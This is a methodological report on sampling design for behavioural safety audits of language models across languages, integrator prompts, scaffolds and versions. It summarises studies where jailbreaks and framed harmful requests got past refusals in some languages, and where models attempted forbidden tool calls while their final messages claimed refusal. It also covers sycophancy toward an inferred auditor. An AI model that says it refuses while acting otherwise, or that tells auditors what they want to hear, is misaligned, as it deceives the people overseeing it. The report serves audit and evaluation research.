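# Sampling Design for Behavioural Audits of Language Models Across Languages, Versions and Integrator Prompts

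## What does a behavioural audit sample, and why can it not test everything?

In a behavioural audit, the auditor sends a language model questions or scenarios and labels each response as a failure or not under a stated rule. Other audits examine a company's management and paperwork, or the inner workings of the model. A behavioural audit needs only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so outsiders can run one. It gives direct evidence only about the inputs the auditor tried, and a deployed model receives far more inputs than that.

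A behavioural audit involves four parties. The developer trains the model and sells access to it. An integrator is a firm or person who builds a product, such as a pharmacy's chat window or a tutoring app, on someone else's model. The user types into that product, and the auditor tests it. Companies have different names for integrators. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" only for the customers who build on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document for the Claude models, calls these customers "operators".

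Integrators steer the model mostly through a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before any user message. This integrator prompt can change behaviour considerably, often on purpose. Anthropic lets integrators adjust or restrict the model's defaults within its usage policies, and gives the example of an airline whose prompt forbids discussing current weather. OpenAI points out that users may not know such instructions exist. An outside auditor may not know either.

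### One question in four configurations

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has a fever of 39.5 °C and asks how much paracetamol to give. The auditor puts this question to one version of one model, in English and in Swahili, under two integrator prompts. One is from a pharmacy chain, which instructs the model to ask for the child's weight before naming a dose. The other is from a mobile phone company, which instructs its general assistant for small screens to keep every answer under forty words.

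Language and integrator prompt are factors, meaning settings that vary, and English and Swahili are two levels of the language factor. A configuration is one combination of language, model version, integrator prompt and anything else the auditor holds fixed, such as temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. This test has four configurations, and the fever question counts as one item across all of them. If the auditor sends it again in the same configuration, the new response is a repeat. The judge, a person or another model, labels each response as a failure or not.

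The judge's rule is hard to write across languages. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, report that most multilingual medical benchmarks translate a question together with its answer and count any departure from that answer as an error, while other researchers hold that the right answer can depend on where the person asking lives. When they surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, anthropologists favoured adapting the answer, and medical and language-technology specialists were divided. They also describe a health chatbot for Indian women that lost marks on a benchmark because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. Both camps would probably accept one paracetamol dose per kilogram everywhere, but they might disagree about when the parent should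 set out for a clinic. An auditor who does not settle this will record some local adaptations as failures and report a language gap that comes partly from the answer key.

Judges also disagree with one another under the same rule. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The demonstration used only 36 prompts, but rating more responses, even 12,000, would not correct for a judge's leniency.

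### The grid and the budget

This report uses a larger invented case from here on. A model has 3 versions still in use, and each works in 12 languages and under 40 integrator prompts. That makes 12 × 40 × 3 = 1,440 configurations. Collecting one response to each of 200 items in every configuration would take 288,000 responses. The auditor can collect only 12,000, about 4% of that total. They could test all 200 items in 60 configurations and leave the other 1,380 untested, or test about eight items in every configuration and leave out the other 192 or so.

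Real deployments have more factors than this. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, list safety filters, company databases, tools, memory and personal settings among the components between a model and its user. Different firms control these components, and each firm generally sees only its own. The user's history is another factor, and nobody can list all its levels. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analysed 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a Google model as the judge to avoid having an OpenAI model grade OpenAI's responses. The judge rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. When it was also given what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

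Cheaper models would increase coverage, but adding a single factor could undo much of the gain. If prices fell tenfold, the auditor could buy 120,000 responses, or 42% of the grid. Adding one factor with three levels (no tools, web search, web search plus memory) would triple the grid to 864,000 and reduce coverage to 14%.

### Repeats, conversations and tools

The figure of 288,000 also counts only one response per case, but a model's decision can change from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each at four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew a refusal in at least one of the twenty runs and full or partial compliance in another. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word, 5 to 12% of requests flipped between seeds, though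 some of those flips came from the judge. Collecting five responses per item and configuration would raise the invented audit's total to 1.44 million.

Conversations multiply the count again. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test with 108 scenarios averaging 3.8 turns, in which a model plays the user. Simulating the user takes about 410 calls and judging takes 108 more, not counting the replies of the agent under test. The whole run cost 17 cents, while a single human evaluator would have cost an estimated $540, or $5 a conversation. At that rate, human labels for 12,000 such conversations would cost $60,000, so judging is the main expense in some audits.

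Costs rise fastest with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Each step takes at least one model call, and a task can run for dozens of steps, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). It puts one pass through a benchmark of software repairs involving images at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that average, 12,000 runs would cost about $22,000 and the full grid $530,000. However, costs vary widely around the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 33-fold spread in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. An auditor of agents should therefore set the budget in money rather than in number of responses, because the price of a response varies so much.

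Agents also need repeated runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could have given either result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one particular model upgrade on a coding task takes about 21 runs. At 21 runs per case, a budget of 12,000 runs covers 571 of 288,000 cases.

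### Random sampling and its error

The auditor must leave most of the grid untested, so the tested part has to support a claim about the rest. Random sampling makes this possible by giving every entry on a list a known chance of selection. The auditor numbers all 288,000 pairs of item and configuration and has a computer pick 12,000 at random. Each pick is as likely to be Swahili under the phone company's prompt as English under the pharmacy's, so the sample's failure rate, averaged over many draws, equals the grid's. An auditor who picks by hand tends to choose languages the team can read and prompts it already has, and a larger sample chosen that way has the same bias.

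The failure rate in a random sample will still differ somewhat from the true rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For an average, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number. For a failure rate p from n independent responses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the failure rate is 5%, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points with 12,000 responses and 0.7 percentage points with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

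A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 4.6% to 5.4%. If the auditor could repeat the sampling and testing many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. In two of Messing's applications, on safety and on political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than one that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt wording.

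The interval also depends on what the 200 items represent. *New Report*, on evaluation statistics, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. For a claim about all similar questions, 12,000 responses to 200 items are not 12,000 independent observations. In the extreme case, 5% of the items fail in every configuration and the others never fail. The audit then has only 200 independent observations, and its standard error is 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.2. Results can also cluster by configuration. Statisticians call the increase in variance from either kind of clustering the design effect.

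### The model's randomness and real differences

Suppose the model's response to the fever question is safe in English but not in Swahili. The model may be worse in Swahili, or it may fail occasionally in both languages and have happened to fail this time in Swahili. Collecting ten responses in each language would help distinguish these explanations. One failure in English and seven in Swahili would suggest that the language matters, while four in English and five in Swahili would not.

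Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of test results into a part from the model's varying answers to a fixed question and a part from differences between questions. The same split works for pairs of item and configuration. If p is the chance that a given pair produces a failure, the variance of a single response is the variance of p across pairs plus the average of p(1 − p). For example, two models might each fail 10% of the time, the first with a one-in-ten chance on every pair and the second by always failing on a tenth of the pairs and never on the rest. The total variance is 0.09 for both, and an audit with one response per pair cannot tell them apart, even though the second model may have 144 bad configurations and the first has none.

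Researchers can separate the two parts by varying one thing at a time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) puts each question to a model with ten random seeds and unchanged wording, then in thirty wordings at temperature zero. Which part is larger depends heavily on what the judge measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to the model's own randomness. For the number of ideas produced, the figures are 4% and 34%. Neither result carries over to safety failures, so an auditor would need a small pilot to learn which part is larger there.

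### Four target quantities

An audit can estimate the failure rate across all real use, estimate the rate in each language or other group, look for the worst configuration, or measure the change since the last audit. A sample that works well for one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

The usage-weighted failure rate weights each configuration by its share of real traffic, so an efficient sample for estimating it takes most responses from the configurations with the most users, roughly in proportion to traffic. In a service with only two configurations, English under the pharmacy's prompt might carry 98% of the traffic and fail 1% of the time, while Swahili under the phone company's prompt carries 2% and fails 30% of the time. The weighted rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%, and the Swahili configuration produces 38% of all failures. A headline of "under 2%" would be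 accurate even though 30% of the answers to the Swahili-speaking parents fail.

The auditor needs a rate for each stratum, a group of configurations sampled separately, such as all those in one language. Splitting the budget equally gives each of the 12 languages 1,000 responses and, at a 5% failure rate, an interval of about 1.4 points either way. If the sample had followed traffic, a language with 0.5% of use would have received 60 responses and an interval of more than 5 points either way. The auditor also has to choose the right groups. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, a breakdown by country alone would have missed most of the variation. High-risk shares by country ranged only from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan, but by type of question they were 8 to 12% for general health information and 33 to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions.

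Traffic matters little when the auditor is searching for the worst configuration. Sampling eight responses from each of the 1,440 configurations would be a poor way to find it. If every configuration failed exactly 1% of the time, about 111 would still show at least one failure in eight, an apparent rate of 12.5% or more, and chance alone would determine which looked worst. The auditor has to test broadly, then retest the suspect configurations with fresh responses. One way to organise the broad test is to use a covering array, in which every combination of levels of any chosen number of factors appears at least once.

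To measure change since the last audit, auditors need to put the same items to the same configurations again, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half. If the comparison ignores which problems each model solved, two models must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Matching the results problem by problem and averaging over repeats lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Auditors cannot match donated conversations this way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but people had asked each model different questions, so some of the rise may reflect changes in what they asked.

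## How much does behaviour change with the system prompt, the wording and the scaffold?

The invented audit's budget allows 300 responses for each of the 40 integrator prompts if spread evenly. If the model failed at about the same rate under every prompt, the auditor could pool those responses or test only a few prompts. But if some prompts doubled the failure rate, pooling would hide them. Recent experiments suggest that either can happen, depending on how the prompts differ. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning usually shifts current models' results by a few percentage points, while changing what it asks for can shift them by tens of points.

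### Rewording the same instruction

Researchers first documented this sensitivity on tests of ability. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, a method that varies trivial features of a prompt, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between fields, and measures the resulting range of accuracy. The range reached 76 percentage points for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Such findings led other researchers to call for multi-prompt evaluation, which means running each test with many wordings and reporting the spread of scores.

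The spread looks much smaller in newer work. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on the same questions from three multiple-choice tests, under harmless system prompts that varied such things as brevity, caution and answer layout. For each model, it calculated the average accuracy under each prompt and then the standard deviation of those averages, which ran from 0.63 points for the steadiest model to 2.63 for the least steady. FormatSpread's figure is a range, which depends only on the extremes, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

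Song and colleagues also convert the standard deviation into a grade from AAA to BBB. They set the boundaries at the quartiles of the models they compare, so about a quarter of the models will get BBB even if all of them are steady. An auditor needs the standard deviation itself, and should be careful about applying it to safety failure rates. A shift of two percentage points hardly matters when accuracy is near 80%, but an increase of that size would triple a failure rate of 1%.

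### Instructions that change the task

Integrators' prompts usually differ in what they ask the model to do, not just in wording, because a pharmacy chain and a phone company want different things from it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how a few sentences of such instructions change an agent's behaviour. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and pressed the models for data they should not have retrieved. Every test within a field used the same basic system prompt, under three conditions: with nothing added, with a warning to check that each request was authorised, or with encouragement to call tools early and often.

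A program then recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call. GPT-5.2 attempted none in 73% of runs with the warning, 31% with the neutral prompt and 16% with the encouragement, a range of 57 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 95%, 80% and 74%, a range of 21 points. The ranges for the other four models fell between these two.

Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its safe share from 21% to 50%, mainly because the share of runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%. An auditor who guessed the effect from reading the prompts would have predicted the opposite. Cartagena and Teixeira do not know why the encouragement had this effect.

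Avoiding tools also accounts for much of Claude's lead. Under the neutral prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs, and a run without tool calls is safe by definition. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share that were safe ranged only from 11% to 24% across the six models. Integrators whose products depend on tool calls can therefore expect a lower share of safe runs than the headline figures.

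The same experiment also tested a milder change of wording, in which half the requests named the tool to use and half described only the goal. This made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. The difference was about 10 points under the neutral prompt, far less than the effect of the sentences added to the system prompt.

What the model writes can also differ from what it does. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A judge who saw only the final message would have passed those 211 runs.

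### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A system prompt can reduce harmful answers by making the model better at recognising unsafe requests, or by making it refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.9) = 1.28, with the same values below zero for 0.2 and 0.1. Then:

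d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, so a lower c means a greater willingness to refuse. Suppose the auditor tries three invented system prompts on the same requests:

| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
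|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Cautious | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The cautious prompt prevents more harmful answers than the plain prompt, but only by turning away more legitimate users. The discerning prompt prevents as many without turning away those extra users. An auditor who sent only unsafe requests would give the cautious and discerning prompts the same score.

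Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague statement of the priority to explicit rules with a fallback for doubtful cases, and each level had three wordings.

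The prompts mainly affected the criterion. The study reports effects as partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor explains after the other factors' effects are removed. Prompt family had an effect of 0.29 on the criterion and 0.08 on discriminability. Prompt clarity had an effect of 0.19 on the criterion and 0.01 on discriminability, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clearer prompts made models refuse more but did not reliably make them better at choosing what to refuse.

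The average criterion fell from 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. With d′ held at 2.4, close to the study's average, this shift would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. That is a modest change compared with the tool-call results, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

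If this pattern holds more widely, an auditor could estimate discriminability by pooling responses across integrator prompts and use the per-prompt samples mainly to find each prompt's criterion. Each sample would need both safe and unsafe requests. But the evidence for the newest models is thin. Ten open-weight models each received 850 requests per prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 in this analysis, to save money. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models are unsafe, so changing one response moves the refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 points. The main pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted every model to those 28 requests, but that check pools all 13 models and provides little evidence about any one of the newest three.

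The judge was also weak. It was a small Llama model that was given only the response, and it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 labels. It did better on refusals, the only label that d′ and c depend on, matching 18 of the rater's 21. But it also labelled as refusals six responses that the rater had classed as offering safe help.

### Scaffolds and answer formats

Many products wrap the model in a scaffold, software that calls the model several times or gives it tools before returning an answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct calls with three scaffolds, using six models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks test social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing too much and too little, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 responses.

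In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and may use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call criticises the first answer, and the model may revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, sends each part to a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

Direct calls gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time across the four benchmarks. ReAct and the critic each lowered that by 0.8 points, within the margin of 2 points that Gringras had registered in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which amounts to one additional unsafe answer in every 14. The averages conceal large differences between models:

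| Model | Safe answers, direct calls | Change under map-reduce (points) | Sycophancy resisted, direct calls | Sycophancy resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
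| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | +0.8 | – | – |

On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Averaged over the five models, the change is 0.4 points, so an auditor who saw only the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

A good part of the overall loss comes from using the map-reduce scaffold with multiple-choice questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts seldom received the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras logged, options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras put the options back, on 200 items, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Users of chat products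 rarely supply answer options, so the 7.3-point loss may not carry over to such products.

Scaffolds with the same name can also behave differently. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular software library, passed the original question to every call and lost 4 points. An auditor who treats "map-reduce" as one level of a factor would merge two quite different configurations.

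Instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of calls. In a further test, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. The most insistent version lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Where the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9% to 32%, much as stricter prompts made the models tested by Gupta and Tanwisuth more likely to refuse. Gringras also found that similar prompts about common misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points.

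The form of the question had effects as large as most of these. Gringras gave five models 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open questions. Switching from multiple-choice to open form raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% for bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% for truthfulness and from 33.7% to 53.3% for sycophancy. On a general knowledge test, the share of correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 did best in open form (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

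Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built most of the test software. Excluding that model from the results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Two political audits with opposite results

Researchers often summarise such experiments by reporting the share of variance that each factor explains. Two audits of political leanings show how easily this misleads. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used the system prompt to give seven models 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to extreme, and put a 70-item questionnaire to each. The prompt explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model explained less than 3% on either.

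Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found nearly the reverse. They also tested seven models, using three political questionnaires and ten instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Model identity explained 90% to 98% of the variance, depending on the axis, while wording explained less than 2%.

Both results can be right. For example, two models might average 40 and 50 across prompts on a 100-point scale. If one paraphrase raises both scores by one point and another lowers both by one point, the variance between models is 5² = 25 and the variance between prompts is 1² = 1, so the models account for 25/26, or 96%, of the total. If the prompts are instead two personas that raise and lower both scores by 30 points, the variance between prompts is 900 and the models' share is 25/925, or 2.7%, even though the models still differ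 by ten points.

A variance share therefore depends on the researcher's choice of prompts as much as on the models. Bućan and colleagues accept this for their own high figure, since they designed the personas to span the political range. They argue that the low figure for models is more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas would have stood out. That seems fair, but the seven models did respond differently to particular personas. This interaction between model and prompt explained a further 5% to 8% of the variance, several times the share explained by model identity alone.

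The same caution applies to Gringras's breakdown, in which the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation and the scaffold only 0.5%. Two of the three scaffolds had almost no effect and the third moved some models in opposite directions, so the scaffold's share can be tiny even when one customer's model loses 15 points. For the 40 integrator prompts, the auditor would do better to report how many points the failure rate moves, and between which prompts, than a share of the variation.

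### The asker whom the model infers

The integrator sets the system prompt and scaffold, but the auditor's own messages can also shift the result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard political questions to six models, varied only what the asker said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses. The models' answers were normally closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 survey questions that divide American voters. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

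Törnberg and Schimmel think that when a prompt doesn't identify the asker, the models already assume someone on the left. When asked to describe who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of the descriptions, often because of the multiple-choice layout. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrat-favoured option 75% of the time. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor left the scores almost unchanged. This would be expected if the models had assumed such an asker all along, but also if they had ignored the introduction.

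The explanation is plausible but not settled. A model's account of what the asker wants may have little to do with how it produces its answers. The two shifts may also differ partly because a score that starts at 75% has more room to fall than to rise. The sentence about being a conservative Republican could also be read as a request for a conservative answer, but the same lopsided pattern appeared, in weaker form, when the askers said only that they worked at a conservative or a progressive think tank.

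Whichever explanation is right, a question about fever may get a different answer when it reads like an exam item than when it reads like a message from a worried parent. Safety auditors should therefore write items the way the product's users write, and where they cannot, they should test how much the style changes the answers.

### How much of the change comes from scoring

The models may be steadier than these results suggest, because the scoring methods may be causing the variation. Older experiments often measured the probability of the first token (the first word or piece of a word that a model would produce) or searched the response for an exact string. A harmless change of layout can alter either result even when the substance of the answer stays the same. Work that Gringras reviews found that instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to wording when researchers grade the text the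 model writes than when they grade its first-token probabilities.

Gringras's own data give the objection considerable support. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. Gringras later replaced the search with a judge model and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. Only one finding stayed much the same. An apparent fall of 28.6 points vanished, another of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6, and an apparent 39% rate of information leaking between calls dropped to 4%. The comparison of question formats has a similar weakness, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones. The gaps of 5 to 20 points therefore combine the effects of format and scoring method. An automated check of 30 open answers about bias found no sign of lenient scoring, but no human rescored the open answers.

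Scoring explains much less of the map-reduce result. Gringras counted a multiple-choice response as unsafe whenever the program could not read it, which happened in 5.7% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 under map-reduce. Excluding those responses reduces the model's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. For DeepSeek V3.2, the same correction slightly increases the loss.

The objection is weakest against Cartagena and Teixeira's results. A model either attempts a call or does not, and the same program checked every run. The program flagged some legitimate requests as violations (3.8% overall and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2), but errors of that size cannot produce a range of 57 points. The two experiments with political personas and partisan askers also scored answers the same way before and after the change, and the models picked those answers from fixed options. Large effects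 of instructions are therefore real, but differences of a few points between paraphrases or answer formats could easily come from the scorer.

The problem remains even with one judge throughout, because its errors may depend on the style that a prompt produces. If the judge marks down answers without a full list of warnings, it would fail many of the short answers that the phone company asks for, and the auditor would attribute to the prompt a difference that may come from the judge. A person can catch this by labelling a sample of responses from each style of prompt. Reading the responses also catches plain mistakes. Gringras compared raw responses with their labels and found a bug that had created a false gap of 48 points in one set of scores.

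## How much does behaviour change with language, and which languages should be tested?

With 1,000 responses in each language, the invented audit could distinguish a 5% failure rate in English from a rate a little above 7% in Swahili. Most of the language gaps that researchers report are larger, but they differ in direction. In one test, a model refused harmful requests 55 percentage points less often in a West African language than in English. In another, most models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The two tests used different models, languages, requests and scoring, and an auditor needs to know how much of a gap comes from each.

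### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu.

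The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (wording a request to get round a model's safeguards). A third model judged each response. Human annotators then checked its labels, and the human label counted where the two disagreed.

Annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's across the languages. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English performance. They did worse in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Swahili, so the gap was not confined to languages with little text online.

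Results varied greatly by type of harm. Jailbreaking produced the worst results, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Swahili, depending on the category. An auditor who measured a "Swahili penalty" on one model and one type of harm could not assume it applied to another model or type of harm.

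The exercise is limited as a comparison of languages because most results come from a single run and some languages received only part of the prompts. The Cantonese test had no jailbreaking prompts, so comparing overall rates would make Cantonese look better than it should relative to Japanese.

### Why other tests disagree

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports the largest gap. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, with 14 harmful requests in each language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

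Two features of the design probably inflate this gap. First, the English requests were blunt, such as how to kill someone without being caught, while those in the African languages used folklore, historical drama or the authority of a traditional ruler to frame a similar aim. Language and framing therefore changed together. Faruna concludes that language matters more than framing, but reports no refusal rate for framed requests in English. Second, the program counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained an English phrase such as "I can't" or had fewer than 20 words, so it would record a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

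The sample is also tiny. With 14 responses per rate, one response moves a rate by 7 points, and a rate of 5 refusals in 14 has a 95% interval of 16% to 61%. Faruna documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages, which shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The published "drift" scores also do not follow the stated formula. For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the reported score is 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%.

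A test with the same requests in every language gave a smaller gap. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, machine-translated 75 requests into five languages and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The judge found no unsafe responses in English and 35 among the 375 in the other languages, or 9.3%. Hindi and Yoruba produced seven each, although far more Hindi text exists online. The counts are small, and zero in 75 is compatible with a true English rate of nearly 5%. The 375 responses are also not independent, because they reuse the same 75 requests.

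The strength of the model explains a good deal of the remaining disagreement. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, wrote safe and unsafe prompts set in African countries and gave them to models in English and in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the responses from 0 to 100 on how well they handled risk and, separately, on the quality of the language. Four of the ten models show the range:

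| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap grows from 2 points for the strongest model to 44 for the weakest. The judge comes from the same company as the top model, which may have raised that model's scores, but that would not explain the order of the other three. Each figure is an average over ten languages, so even GPT-5.6 Luna could have a larger gap in one of them.

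The choice of requests can reverse the effect of switching languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English and Korean with expert-written requests about national security and public safety. The requests used tricks such as role play or disguised text, and judges scored each response from 0 to 100 by how much harmful detail it gave. Switching to Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and Mistral Large 3's score by 28.

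Lee and colleagues then removed the tricks, asked for the same things in a sentence or two, and counted how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but its direction varied between groups of models. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. Five open-weight models complied 6 points more often in Korean, although they had scored 13.7 points lower in Korean when the requests used tricks. The remaining four models, all Korean, showed mixed results.

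The authors suggest that their experts had refined the tricks in English against American models, and that translation made them less effective. This explanation fits the reversal in the open-weight models well. Testing a translated jailbreak shows whether that jailbreak still works after translation. A Korean attacker would write a different one, so an auditor interested in deliberate misuse needs attacks that people developed in the target language.

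These tests suggest that the gap between English and other languages is probably large for small models in languages they write badly, and much smaller for the strongest models. They do not justify assuming that any particular model has no gap, or even that it behaves more safely in English.

### Translation changes the question

In the joint exercise, the translator who prepared the Cantonese prompts found that machine translation software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, and had to edit its output heavily. Even a fluent translation may not test what the original prompt tested. The annotators judged the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and in that context some prompts written to test malicious use no longer did so.

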